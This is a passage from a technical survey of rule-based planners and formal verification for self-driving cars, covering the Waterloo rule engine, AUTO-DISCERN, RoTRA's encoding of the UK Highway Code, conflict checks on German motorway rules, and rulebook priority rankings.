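On ordinary stretches of road, however, the car keeps driving by default. One rule is, in effect, IF the car is in a driving lane AND not near an intersection or crosswalk THEN Track-Speed at the limit. It has no condition about other road users, because more cautious rules are supposed to override it when someone is in the way. But the car's software could not detect animals, so if a moose were standing in the lane, the software would treat the road as empty, this rule would fire, and the car would keep going. The emergency stop would not trigger, because it applies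 only when no rule fires.

Both defaults make the rule base complete. A more useful check than completeness would list the scenes that only a default or a very broad rule decides, and have a person review them. Bouchard concedes that it is difficult to assess how much of the ODD the rules cover. He suggests training a learning agent to seek out scenes that end in an emergency stop, including those in which no rule fired. This search would find the gaps that the emergency stop covers, but it would miss scenes like the one with the moose, which do not end in an emergency stop.

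### 110 kilometres in Waterloo

The test drive covered 110 kilometres of two-lane commercial roads with many parked vehicles, which the car passed by moving partly into the oncoming lane. It crossed 108 four-way intersections and 216 T-intersections, and made 84 left turns across traffic that had the right of way. Every intersection and turn count that Bouchard and colleagues report is a multiple of twelve, which suggests that the car repeated a fixed route, perhaps twelve times. If so, the total of 324 intersections includes only about 27 different ones.

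The engine was fast enough for the car. It could make up to 300 decisions a second, while the car's other components typically ran at 10 cycles a second. It was this fast partly because it re-evaluated a rule only when a fact in the rule's condition had changed. On the road, it skipped more than two thirds of the thesis's 75 rules on average.

The safety driver intervened 58 times, or once every 1.9 kilometres. In the thesis, Bouchard blamed none of these interventions on the rules, but the later paper attributes 21 of them (36%) to the caution of the driving rules. At some intersections the tracking software could not tell whether a vehicle was parked or moving slowly, and the car waited indefinitely. The other 37 interventions (64%) happened because the car met something outside its ODD, mostly road users its software could not detect, such as animals, bicycles and heavy vehicles.

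A rule book in the thesis shows how this can happen. One rule makes the car yield at a stop sign if any vehicle that is not parked is near the intersection and has no stop sign of its own. If the tracker fails to recognise a parked vehicle as parked, the rule fires again at every decision until that vehicle leaves. Perception supplied the wrong fact, but the designers had decided what the car should do when tracking was uncertain. Waiting was probably the safer choice, but it led to these 21 interventions.

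Bouchard and colleagues convert the result into "98% autonomy", using a measure from Bojarski and colleagues' 2016 work at Nvidia on a neural network that steers a car. The measure charges six seconds for each intervention. The average time between interventions was a little over 5 minutes 30 seconds, or 330 seconds, so the share of time without human control is

1 − 6/330 ≈ 0.982.

The result depends heavily on counting each intervention as six seconds. If each counted as twenty seconds, the same drive would score about 94%. The measure also ignores what would have happened if the driver had not intervened, so getting stuck at an empty junction counts the same as failing to detect a cyclist.

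The Nvidia network also reached about 98%. Bouchard and colleagues describe the two results as similar but concede that the comparison is not rigorous, because the tasks and the ODDs were different. The network turned sensor data directly into steering commands, while the rule engine chose manoeuvres and left the steering to other software. Because of these differences, the percentages cannot show which method drives better.

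### Tracing a wrong decision and repairing it

The stronger claim for the rule engine is that an engineer can find the cause of a bad decision. Bouchard works through a case at an intersection with many vehicles and pedestrians, where the expert wanted the car to pass an obstacle but the engine commanded an emergency stop.

The engine works backwards from the decision to the rules that proposed it. Only one rule had proposed an emergency stop: IF a vehicle ahead is in the car's path AND heading towards the car THEN Emergency-Stop. The software then removes from the scene everything that this rule did not use. This leaves one vehicle, which had briefly pointed towards the car while turning left through the intersection.

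Next, the expert looks up the labelled scenes that depend on the same rule. These scenes show a vehicle coming straight at the car, where an emergency stop is right. The two cases differ in where the other vehicle is, so the expert repairs the rule by excluding vehicles inside an intersection. The finished rule book has this exclusion. The expert adds the new scene to the labelled set, and the learning algorithm adjusts the rules until they agree with all the scenes again. A repair therefore cannot undo a labelled decision without someone noticing, but it can still change decisions in scenes that nobody has labelled. For instance, the rule no longer reacts to a vehicle heading for the car inside an intersection, so some other rule has to cover that danger.

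Bouchard and colleagues warn that the repair may not fix the original fault. Before adding a scene, the expert sets irrelevant details to "undefined", because the algorithm might otherwise build needlessly complicated rules around them. The algorithm therefore learns from a simplified scene. On the road, all the other vehicles are present, and one of them may trigger another cautious rule that did not apply in the simplified scene. The engineer has to run the full scene again and, if the car still stops, repeat the process.

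Sometimes the diagnosis shows that the rules are fine and perception supplied a wrong fact. The engineer then leaves the rules alone, since changing them to fit one faulty reading could cause wrong decisions in other situations.

Bouchard calls the expert's search for causes a key bottleneck in this process, and after each change someone still has to tune numerical thresholds on real data. *TrafficSignBench* (2026), a test of how well driving software obeys traffic signs, describes rule-based planners in general as easy to interpret but hard to extend to complex or unfamiliar situations. It describes learned planners as flexible but without explicit guarantees that they follow the rules. Some researchers now use rule-based planners to train learned ones. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) records the internal steps of three rule-based planners in simulation and uses them as training data. The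 three can choose differently in the same scene, so the method uses whichever planner drives best in each scenario.

### Defaults and exceptions in AUTO-DISCERN

Ranking manoeuvres by caution is not the only way to settle conflicts. Kothawade, Khandelwal and colleagues (2021), in *AUTO-DISCERN*, describe a system from the University of Texas at Dallas with 35 hand-written rules that attach exceptions to each action. A default gives a reason to consider an action, and an exception blocks it. For a lane change to the left, the rules are roughly:

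- Default: consider changing left IF an obstacle that is not an automobile is close ahead in the lane AND the car can swerve around it.
- Exception: do not change left IF the left lane is not clear.

The system considers every action that fits the current goal, removes those with an active exception and chooses the best of the rest. This keeps the reasons for and against an action together, so each action is easy to review. But a new danger may need an exception under several actions. In the Waterloo engine, by contrast, a single new rule for Decelerate-To-Halt overrides Pass-Obstacle, Follow-Leader and Track-Speed.

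*AUTO-DISCERN* can print the chain of reasoning behind a decision as a proof tree. In one example, the car changes left because it intends to merge and the left lane is clear. The lane counts as clear because "there is no evidence" that it is blocked. This is the closed-world reasoning described in the previous section, so if perception misses a vehicle in the left lane, the system still treats the lane as clear. An auditor can at least see from the printed proof that the decision relied on a lack of evidence that the lane was blocked.

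The tests were much more limited than Waterloo's. Kothawade and colleagues ran the rules on their own test scenarios and on hand-annotated frames from KITTI, a public collection of recorded driving scenes. In the frames for which they report times, the slowest decision took 873 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about twelve metres. They planned for one decision a second. The recorded scenes did not change with the system's choices, so the tests don't show what would have happened after a bad one.

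Kothawade and colleagues nevertheless argue that the system will in theory never make a wrong decision if its rules and inputs are correct. Most of the difficulty lies in meeting those two conditions. Missing or uncertain information about other road users caused most of the 58 interventions on the Waterloo drive, and a proof tree would not have supplied that information.

They do propose rules that catch some bad inputs. Suppose a piece of tape on a sign makes the vision software read a limit of 35 as 85. One rule compares that reading with a reasonable maximum for the surroundings and uses the lower figure, so the car does not drive at 85 in a city. The same rule would accept a 35 misread as 45, because 45 is a plausible limit on many city streets.

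## The UK Highway Code written as 313 rules

The rules in the Waterloo engine and *AUTO-DISCERN* reflect engineers' views of good driving, but Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022) based theirs on the Highway Code, the UK's official guide for drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. In *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, they analysed all 307 rules in the Code and wrote a program, RoTRA (Rules of the Road Advisor), that contains 313 rules. They left out rules that don't concern automated cars, such as the advice against tinted glasses in poor visibility, and split some others into several.

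A car sends RoTRA a description of its surroundings and what it is about to do, and RoTRA returns the actions that the Code requires or recommends. The car's own software then determines whether to take them.

### How a car asks for advice

A query has three parts. The context is either "standard" or "emergency". The beliefs are the facts that the car holds about the scene, such as a red light ahead. The intentions are what it is about to do, such as approaching a traffic light. Each rule has the same three parts and a list of actions. A rule applies if

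- its context is the same as the car's,
- all its beliefs are among the car's beliefs, and
- all its intentions are among the car's intentions.

RoTRA returns the actions of every rule that applies, each labelled "must" or "should". In the Code, "must" marks a legal requirement and "should" marks advice. In one timing test, a car approaching a red light sent fifteen beliefs and one intention, and RoTRA responded in about a millisecond.

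Because the test checks only for facts that are present, adding a belief can make more rules apply but can never stop one from applying. RoTRA therefore avoids the closed-world reasoning of *AUTO-DISCERN*, but the car must report negative facts explicitly. For example, one of the fifteen beliefs was that the vehicle does not fit in the central reservation. The program treats this belief as a name with no link to its opposite.

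### Two rules about fog lights

Rule 226, in the Highway Code's *Driving in adverse weather conditions (226 to 237)*, requires headlights in seriously reduced visibility, which generally means less than 100 metres. Drivers may also use fog lights, but must switch them off when visibility improves. Collenette and colleagues wrote this rule as two facts in Prolog, a logic programming language. The first is:

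`rule(r226a, standard, [visibilitySeriouslyReduced], [], [must-headlights_on, should-fog_lights_on]).`

The entries are the rule's name, context, beliefs, intentions (none here) and actions. The second fact covers better weather:

`rule(r226b, standard, [visibilityClear], [], [must-fog_lights_off]).`

The Code's "may" has turned into "should", so a permission has become a recommendation.

Rule 236 bans fog lights except in seriously reduced visibility and repeats another rule's requirement to switch them off. Collenette and colleagues saw no practical difference between the two rules on when fog lights must be off, but they kept such duplicates so that a reader can compare the program with the Code rule by rule.

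The duplicate can matter, though. In a light mist, a car might report visibility as neither "seriously reduced" nor "clear", so neither half of Rule 226 applies and only the ban in Rule 236 covers the case. If faulty perception software reports both beliefs, RoTRA's advice is that the fog lights should be on and must be off.

### The missing conflict check

RoTRA does not check whether its advice is contradictory. Collenette and colleagues leave the choice to the car. A "must" action takes priority over a "should" action, and if two "should" actions conflict, the car may follow either or neither. But if two "must" actions conflict, a car designed to obey the law has no rule for choosing between them.

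They thought a consistency check would be practical because only a limited number of rules contain a "must". The check would first need a list of the beliefs and actions throughout the Code that exclude each other. Without that list, a checker would report a conflict between r226a and r226b, because the two facts don't rule out visibility that is both clear and seriously reduced. Other researchers have used a solver to look for conflicts in German traffic rules.

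The Code also has an implicit hierarchy, which RoTRA does not model. A police officer directing traffic overrides a temporary sign, which overrides a permanent one, which overrides everyday rules. If an officer waves a car through a red light, the labels don't resolve the conflict, because stopping at the light and obeying the officer are both legal duties. The car's own software would need to include the hierarchy.

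### "Considerate" and other words without numbers

When a car leaves a foggy area with its fog lights still on, RoTRA returns four "must" actions: switch the fog lights off, be considerate to others, drive with care and attention, and do not drive dangerously. Collenette and colleagues think consideration is very difficult to define and measure, and they did not try to do so.

In a small simulation, simple cars drove through three scenarios on a grid: passing a traffic light, overtaking a slow vehicle and turning right across oncoming traffic. A "reactive" car followed all of RoTRA's advice. A "morally bankrupt" car followed only the "must" actions and otherwise tried to finish as fast as possible. Both obeyed the traffic light, but the morally bankrupt car stayed in the overtaking lane after passing and turned right in front of oncoming traffic.

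Collenette and colleagues would fail that car in a driving test, although they describe it as driving legally, strictly speaking. It may be driving illegally by their own labels, since consideration is a "must". The car could ignore this requirement because no software can carry out "be considerate" as written. They suggest that following the more specific "should" actions can partly replace it, as it did for the reactive car.

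In *Structured Natural Language for expressing Rules of the Road*, Irvine, Bruto da Costa and colleagues at the University of Warwick (2023) list phrases that a machine can't apply, such as "slow down" (to what speed?) and "when it is safe to do so". Their restricted English has the form IF a cause, you MUST or MUST NOT do something, UNLESS an exception applies. It still allows vague terms, so a rule's author can write that the distance to a junction is "sufficient" or that it is more than 10 metres, but only the second can be checked without further definitions. A duty to "be aware" of something can't be checked at all.

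A translation into a precise grammar can still be unfaithful to the original. The language has MUST and MUST NOT but no "should" or "may". In the Warwick version of Rule 236, a driver in fog with seriously reduced visibility MUST turn on the fog lights, which the Code only permits and RoTRA recommends. The Warwick version also bans fog lights in better visibility only "IF Fog is present", so it does not ban using them on a clear, dry night. These differences can be found only by comparing the translation with the original text.

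### Rules that drivers sensibly break

Human drivers sometimes pass a red light or mount the pavement to make room for an emergency vehicle. In *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, Sartor and Wyner (2025) want automated cars to be able to reason about such violations. They wrote some of the Code's junction rules in Logical English, a restricted English that software translates into Prolog. In their design, a machine-learning system proposes an action, such as entering a junction, and a logic component checks it against the rules.

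The car may still break a rule. Detectors such as speed cameras record the act but not the reason for it. They report to a "validator", a program that acts as a police officer or judge. The validator also receives the car's account of the circumstances and decides whether to impose a penalty.

Rule 171 requires drivers to stop behind the line at a stop sign and then wait for a safe gap. Sartor and Wyner's example version is roughly:

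- IF the vehicle is at the junction AND sees a stop sign AND sees a solid white line AND has no exception THEN it must stop behind the line.
- IF the vehicle is an emergency vehicle THEN it has an exception.
- IF the vehicle has a justification THEN it has an exception.

As written, the example exempts a car with any justification. The car's justification is its overall goal, which can be a time constraint, so a car in a hurry is as exempt as one rushing a patient to hospital. An ambulance is exempt even when it is not on a call. The example also leaves out the safe gap, so a car without an exception would never leave the line, as in the toy rule base.

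Two other mechanisms limit rule-breaking. If the car detects a road user it might hit, it follows the rules that would prevent the collision. The car also has a stock of penalty points and can break a rule only if it has enough left for the penalty. Losing points lowers its willingness to take risks in proportion, so a car with 12 points that loses 3 becomes a quarter less willing.

Sartor and Wyner call their treatment of these decisions a proof of concept. They have not formally defined how a justification should affect what the car intends to do. They were also still moving the violation rules from an earlier version into the current system. They have connected the rules to traffic simulators but leave measuring the results to future work.

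### Thirty properties of three junction rules

Alves, Dennis and Fisher (2021), in *A Double-Level Model Checking Approach for an Agent-Based Autonomous Vehicle*, obtained verification results for only three of the UK Highway Code's fourteen junction rules. Rule 170 requires drivers to give way to pedestrians who have started to cross and to wait for a safe gap. Rule 171 covers stop signs, and Rule 172 covers giving way to traffic on the main road.

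The driver was built in two versions. The first is a timed automaton, a diagram of states and transitions with clocks that limit when each transition can happen. UPPAAL, a model checker for such diagrams, verified 18 properties of this version. The second is a working program, an "agent" with beliefs, goals and plans. AJPF, a tool that explores the program's possible runs, verified 12 properties, with no check taking longer than ten seconds.

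The 30 properties vary widely in value. One of the more useful is that the car never enters the junction while a road user is crossing, which UPPAAL confirmed for one, two and three road users. Four others confirm time limits that the modellers chose themselves because the Code gives none. Three more establish that each road user is either crossing or away from the junction, but these are the only two states a road user can have in the model.

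The AJPF properties mostly concern the agent's beliefs. For example, one property requires that the car enter only if it believes there is a safe gap and no road user. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian and enters still satisfies this property.

The junction in the agent program is a grid of nine squares with one automated car. Alves and colleagues did not model speed, trajectories or collision avoidance. A safe gap is a yes/no signal from the simulated surroundings. The results therefore show that the car waits for the signal, but not that the gap is long enough. None of the 30 properties guarantees that a waiting car will eventually go.

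Alves and colleagues formalised the rules in temporal logic, which can express "wait until there is a gap" but cannot describe the gap. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (Schwammberger and Alves, 2021) therefore uses a logic of road space. This logic treats a pedestrian as a static object that is either present or absent. Its road model has no pavements, so it cannot represent someone walking towards the kerb.

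*Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (Alves and Schwammberger, 2022) uses this logic to define a safe gap as free space at least as large as the car's "size". It does not specify this size because it depends on the road surface, the weather and the brakes. Under a literal reading of the definition, a five-metre gap would be safe for a five-metre car.

In the same paper, Alves and Schwammberger drew timed automata for Rules 170 and 171. They planned to run the automata for several rules side by side in UPPAAL to find conflicts, and to verify an agent that follows the rules, but had done neither. Their example of a conflict is a red light with a green arrow, where the arrow allows a turn that the light forbids. These rules are consistent in the sense used here, because a car that waits at the light obeys both, but the red-light rule lacks an exception for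 the arrow. They also want a fallback for "broken" rules, so that a car doesn't wait forever at a defective traffic light.

Collenette and colleagues likewise only propose verifying a car that uses RoTRA. They suggest using AJPF to prove that its control software never ignores a "must". The car would then be guaranteed to follow the rules of the road, provided that RoTRA represents them correctly and the car reports its surroundings accurately. But the morally bankrupt car could also pass this check, at least for instructions specific enough to test.

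### Testing a car that contains no rules

Written rules can also be used to test a car whose software contains none. Bruto da Costa, Irvine and colleagues (2024), in *Ontology-based Scenario Generation for Automated Driving Systems Verification and Validation*, turn a rule into a test by swapping its two halves. One of their rules is:

IF the car is in a lane with a solid line on its left THEN it must not turn left or change lane to the left.

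The inverted version is:

IF the car must not turn left or change lane to the left THEN it is in a lane with a solid line on its left.

The inverted rule serves only to build scenes. It is false as a statement about traffic, since a car may have to stay in its lane for many reasons other than a solid line. The Warwick researchers start with an unrelated car, lane and solid line, and assert that the car must not go left. An ontology reasoner then places the car in the lane and the line on its left. This produces a scene in which the original rule applies, ready to be converted into a simulation.

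For a rule about zebra crossings, the method produced a two-lane urban road with a speed limit of 30 and a pedestrian 10 to 20 metres ahead of the car. The researchers assumed these distances, which the rule does not specify. If the limit is 30 mph, a car travelling at that speed and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 13 metres to stop, so even an ideal driver could not stop before reaching a pedestrian 10 metres ahead.

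Overtaking takes several steps, each with its own conditions. A sequence with *n* conditions gives *n* + 1 tests: one in which every condition holds, and one for each condition that fails. In one failure test, a vehicle behind starts to overtake first, and in another, the vehicle just passed speeds up and closes the gap as the car moves back in.

These tests need only the road situation and the car's visible behaviour, so they suit a learned policy as well as a rule engine. RoTRA also requires the car to report its beliefs in RoTRA's vocabulary, and a network that turns camera images directly into steering commands may have no list of beliefs to report. A failed test shows which rule the car broke and in which scene, but not why. A pass covers only the scenes tested. Bruto da Costa and colleagues generated scenarios but do not report testing a car with them.

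*Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process* (Schwammberger, Harper and colleagues, 2022) describes turning Highway Code rules into questions about recorded simulation data to judge whether the car followed them. For a left turn, one question is whether the car stayed behind a cyclist as it approached the side road. Such checks can cover several rules at once, which matters because a design that satisfies each rule separately may still fail when they apply together. Combining these checks with formal proofs was still a proposal.

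Bruto da Costa and colleagues also define a deadlock, a situation in which the rules forbid every available action. They leave the search for deadlocks to future work, but four of their sample rules produce one. If a pedestrian is standing in front of a car on a one-way road, and the car's lane has solid lines on both sides, the car must not go left, right, forwards or backwards. This deadlock ends when the pedestrian moves, so a useful search would have to distinguish temporary deadlocks from permanent ones.

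## Finding and ranking conflicts between traffic rules

RoTRA returns every instruction that applies but doesn't check whether a car can follow them all. Becker ran such a check on nine German motorway rules and found three that conflict with one another. These conflicts came mostly from how people had written the rules down, not from the law. Other conflicts are real, and a car may have no way to obey every rule at once. It then needs a ranking to decide which rule to break.

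### Rules about what happens over time

Becker took the nine rules from Klemens Esterle's 2021 doctoral thesis, which states them in temporal logic, an extension of ordinary logic that adds words for time. The most common version, linear temporal logic, has *always*, *eventually*, *next* (true at the next moment) and *until* (one thing stays true until another becomes true).

An earlier paper by Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, shows how a legal text becomes such a formula. They split each rule into a premise and a conclusion, look for exceptions elsewhere in the law, and add "and the exception does not apply" to the premise. German law bans overtaking on the right, but makes exceptions for acceleration lanes, lanes that branch off, dense traffic, and built-up areas away from motorways. The result is roughly:

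The car never passes another vehicle on the right whenever traffic is not dense, the car is either outside a built-up area or on a motorway, and it is not on an acceleration lane or a lane that branches off.

Passing is itself a sequence in which the car is behind the other vehicle *until* it is to that vehicle's right, and then stays to the right *until* it is in front. A condition on a single moment could not express this, because a car to the right of another may be overtaking it or falling back.

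Like the UK Highway Code, German law leaves out many of the numbers that such a formula needs. For their tests, Esterle and colleagues counted traffic as dense when at least eight vehicles were within 20 metres. The law also requires an overtaking driver to be "substantially" faster than the other vehicle. A court had set the minimum difference at 10 km/h for trucks, so the researchers used that figure for cars too.

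They then ran six formulas on recordings of real traffic, partly to find mistakes in the formulas. If nearly every driver breaks a rule, its formula is probably wrong. No rule was broken that often, but roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the vehicle behind, and drivers in the German recording were too close to the vehicle ahead about 8% of the time. Either many drivers break the law or the formulas are stricter than the law, and the recordings alone do not show which.

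### What counts as a conflict

Becker redrew the nine rules as Traffic Sequence Charts, diagrams that show traffic situations one after another. Each rule has a history, a future and a consequence. Whenever the history has just happened and the future follows it, the consequence must hold during that future. For example, an overtaking rule might require a car that has been behind another vehicle (the history) and then moves past it (the future) to be at least 10 km/h faster than that vehicle while passing (the consequence).

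To check for conflicts, Becker requires a trajectory (a record of how all the vehicles move over time) in which an IF–THEN rule's trigger occurs at least once and its consequence holds while it does. Finding a trajectory that breaks none of the rules is not enough, because an IF–THEN rule is broken only if its trigger occurs and its consequence fails. A car alone on the motorway therefore obeys every rule about overtaking, even a contradictory one such as "IF overtaking THEN drive above 100 km/h and below 80 km/h".

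A conflict within a set of rules can also go undetected if a trajectory triggers one rule in the first minute and another in the tenth, because it can then obey both without the two ever applying together. Becker prevents this by requiring the triggers to overlap. The method picks one rule as the innermost, and the future of every other rule must start before the innermost rule's future and end after it. Some rules have time limits that stop them from fitting inside the others, so the method tries each rule as the innermost.

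The test itself has two steps:

1. Can the triggers of all these rules occur together? If not, the rules cannot conflict.
2. If they can, is there a trajectory in which all the consequences hold as well? If not, report a conflict.

Each step uses one of Becker's two approximate models of movement from the introduction. Step 1 uses the strict model, which allows less than a real car can do. Its cars follow smooth curves, steer within their limits and never exceed a sideways acceleration of 0.4 g. Step 2 uses the loose model, which allows more than a real car can do. It describes the vehicles only at the start and end of each time step, and a time step can last as long as necessary, so a whole overtaking manoeuvre can fit into one time step.

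A reported conflict is therefore real, at least for the rules as written, because the situation can arise and no way of driving resolves it. If the models were swapped, the tool would raise false alarms, since it might fail to find a solution only because of the strict model's limits.

As a trade-off, the tool misses some conflicts. In the test on the nine rules, step 1 covered only ten time steps of three seconds each, so it could overlook a conflict that takes more than 30 seconds to develop. Step 2 can overlook a conflict that exists only because cars cannot brake or turn fast enough. Becker accepts these limits and does not claim that the result proves the rules consistent.

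### Three clashing rules out of nine

Any of the nine rules can be the innermost one, and each of the other eight can be present or absent, which gives 9 × 2^8 = 2,304 cases. The tool sent only 467 of them to the solver and worked out the rest from earlier answers. For example, if two rules conflict, it doesn't need to test larger sets that contain both. The analysis took about 80 seconds on a laptop and never had to check a set of more than three rules. With twenty rules, the solver would at worst have to check over ten million cases, so the method will be useful for a whole traffic code only if these shortcuts keep working. Nobody has yet tried it on a whole code. In their survey of the field, *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) call encoding an entire code arduous and note that researchers often start with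 a subset such as motorway rules.

The tool found three rules that each conflict with the other two. One of them, the keep-right rule, forbids the car to use any lane but the right one, so it conflicts with both of the others, which apply to cars that change lanes or pass. German law is less strict. Drivers must keep "as far to the right as possible", but they may ignore this in dense traffic on multi-lane roads and are expected to overtake on the left. The keep-right formula lacks these exceptions, and adding them would be the natural fix.

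The remaining conflict is between the ban on overtaking on the right and a lane-change rule. Becker attributes it to the way the ban became a chart:

IF the car overtakes on the right THEN it is on an acceleration lane.

This rule puts the forbidden behaviour in the trigger and the exception in the consequence, which looks odd but is logically sound. It is equivalent to "IF the car is not on an acceleration lane THEN it does not overtake on the right", because both versions rule out the same trajectories. But the conflict check treats them differently because it requires the trigger to occur. For the second version, it searches for a car driving normally in an ordinary lane. For the first, it must find a car overtaking on the right, on an acceleration lane, while obeying the lane-change rule, and no such trajectory exists.

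An exception in the consequence is not always a mistake. *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions* (Manas and Paschke) puts one there for emergency vehicles: IF the car is at a red light THEN it stops before the line OR an emergency vehicle is behind it and it crosses the line. The trigger is an ordinary red light, and the consequence includes a normal way to comply, so the conflict check would work on this rule.

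The three conflicts are worth finding because a car follows the formalised rules, and a planner given the keep-right formula would never overtake. However, none of them is good evidence that German motorway law contradicts itself. In a second experiment, on rules drawn by a student with no training in formal specification, the check was again best at catching formalisation errors. The most common fault Becker has seen is a sequence of drawings that would require a vehicle to teleport. For each conflict among several rules, the tool also produces a trajectory that leads into it, so the engineer can examine the situation and judge whether the law or the drawing is at fault.

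Esterle and colleagues did find a conflict in the law, but this check could miss it. German law gives traffic on a motorway's main carriageway the right of way over joining traffic. Its zipper rule also requires drivers in a continuing lane to let in vehicles from an ending lane, one at a time. Nothing in the regulation makes the zipper rule an exception to the right of way, and after a collision the two drivers often share the blame. Yet a driver in the continuing lane can comply with both rules by slowing gently and making room. A search for one lawful trajectory would not reveal the contradiction, which concerns who is at fault when neither driver gives way.

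### Other drivers may not cooperate

Rules pass Becker's check if the solver finds a single trajectory that satisfies them. The solver also sets the movements of the other vehicles, so it can place a gap exactly where the car needs one. Real traffic may not leave that gap, so a car can have no lawful option even when its rules are consistent.

Model checking can cover every combination of movements if the model is small enough. *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications* (Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues, 2026) divides the road into a grid and adds words for space, such as *front* and *left*, to temporal logic. One formula requires that the car and another vehicle always occupy different cells. The paper's tool lists every sequence of movements that fits a given formula, so an engineer could describe a collision and get back all the ways it can happen in the model.

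Finding conflicts is difficult because there are so many possible sequences of vehicle positions. On a grid of five by three cells, two vehicles have 15 × 15 = 225 possible placements at each moment, so there are about 577 billion sequences of five moments. If each vehicle can only stay put or move one cell forward, at most 225 × 4^4 = 57,600 remain. The fastest of the three algorithms by Tulcan and colleagues uses assumptions of this kind, but it still needed 20.5 seconds for one vehicle following another along a single lane of 18 cells. They intend it for work done in advance, such as generating test cases. The algorithm also relies on the movement assumptions not contradicting each other, and somebody has to check this beforehand.

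A check that runs while the car is driving has to consider fewer possibilities. In *MakSafe*, Labzhaniia, Deantoni and colleagues (2026) branch only on the car's own choices and assume that every other vehicle keeps its current acceleration. They test the rule that the car must always be more than two seconds from a collision with the vehicle ahead. In their example, the car is travelling at 5 metres per second and is about to enter one of two lanes, each with a vehicle 5.5 metres ahead, measured bumper to bumper. The vehicle in the left lane is also travelling at 5 metres per second, so the gap would stay constant. The one in the right lane is travelling at 2 metres per second, so the car would close the gap in about 1.8 seconds, which breaks the rule.

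The same opening scene is therefore safe or unsafe depending on what the car does next. A single check takes well under a millisecond. Its result holds only if the other vehicles move as forecast. If the vehicle in the left lane brakes, that lane may be unsafe as well.

### Ranking the rules instead of the actions

Suppose a car is travelling too fast to stop before an obstacle and can only avoid it by crossing a double solid line. The rules "do not collide" and "do not cross a double line" are consistent on most roads, but here the car cannot obey both. If it chose the most cautious manoeuvre, as the Waterloo engine does, it would brake and hit the obstacle.

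*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the method that nuTonomy, a developer of self-driving cars, used for such cases. A rulebook ranks rules by priority and uses the ranking to compare whole trajectories. Each rule is a score rather than an IF–THEN pair, and it measures how badly a trajectory violates a requirement, with 0 for full compliance. For example, a speed-limit rule can count the seconds spent above the limit, so that a car that has to speed does so as briefly as possible. With a yes-or-no rule, slowing down again would not improve the trajectory's score.

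Trajectory *x* is at least as good as trajectory *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more than *y* does, there is a higher-priority rule that *x* violates less. In the example, the collision rule ranks above the double-line rule:

| Trajectory | Collision (higher priority) | Double line (lower priority) |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane and brake | 1 | 0 |
| Cross the line | 0 | 1 |

Crossing the line is worse under the double-line rule but better under the higher-ranked collision rule, so it is at least as good as staying. The reverse does not hold. Staying is worse under the collision rule and no higher-ranked rule makes up for that, so the car crosses the line.

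The answer changes if a vehicle is coming the other way. Censi and colleagues tested this with a car at 9.5 metres per second and two vehicles that suddenly appear 12 metres away, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards it. They limited braking to 3.5 metres per second squared, so the car would need 9.5²/(2 × 3.5) ≈ 12.9 metres to stop and could not avoid a collision. With a single rule against all collisions, scored by impact speed, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to brake. They then split the rule in two and ranked avoiding collisions that are the car's own fault above avoiding those that another driver causes. With this ranking, the planner stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed. The new ranking puts avoiding blame ahead of reducing impact speed, and no consistency check can justify that choice.

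### When the ranking gives no single answer

A rulebook may leave some rules unranked relative to each other. Another example from Censi and colleagues involves a stationary obstacle, four possible trajectories and four rules. The rule against being blocked has the highest priority, and the preference for short paths has the lowest. Lane keeping and clearance from the obstacle fall between them but are not ranked against each other.

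| Trajectory | Blocked | Leaves lane | Too close | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*: drive up to the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| *b*: squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | second |
| *c*: pass outside the lane | 0 | 1 | 0 | third |
| *d*: pass outside the lane, wider | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

All the others beat *a* because they are not blocked, and *c* beats *d* because it is shorter. That leaves *b* and *c* as the two best answers. The rulebook does not rank them against each other, because *b* is worse on clearance, *c* is worse on lane keeping, and they score the same on the only rule above those two.

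Censi and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because a regulator can fix the priorities that matter and leave the rest to manufacturers. The car still has to choose a trajectory, so nuTonomy's developers added priorities until every pair of rules had an order. The car takes *b* if lane keeping ranks above clearance, and *c* if clearance ranks higher. If the obstacle is a broken-down car with someone standing beside it, that ranking can affect the person's safety. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) requires from the start that any two rules be either ranked or equal, so that any two trajectories can be compared.

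Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* that under a complete order, a trivial difference on a high-priority rule outweighs everything below it. A trajectory with violation scores of 3.005 on the first rule and 100 on the second beats one with scores of 3.006 and 2. To address this, they sort violations into bands, so that exceeding the speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h counts the same, while exceeding it by 10 km/h counts as worse. But somebody has to choose the bands, and within a band, the trajectory that violates the higher-priority rule more can win.

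In the main example from Halder and colleagues, a broken-down car blocks the lane. Collision avoidance ranks first, then progress, then lane keeping, so the best trajectory leaves the lane, passes the obstacle and returns. If lane keeping ranked above progress, the automated car would stay behind the obstacle. Halder and colleagues recommend that a human operator or an automated checker approve any manoeuvre that deliberately breaks a rule, with a fail-safe manoeuvre ready in case approval does not come.

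Planners that have to run fast often replace the strict order with weights. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype from the truck developer Torc Robotics that makes a new plan ten times a second. The planner sorts nine families of rules into four tiers: safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. It calculates a penalty for each violation by multiplying the violation's square by a weight, which is much larger for the higher tiers. If the weights for safety and comfort were 1,000 and 1, a safety violation of 0.1 would have a penalty of 10 and a comfort violation of 4 would have a penalty of 16, so the planner would accept the safety violation to avoid the comfort violation. Hajieghrary and colleagues acknowledge that the weights favour the ranking without guaranteeing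 it.

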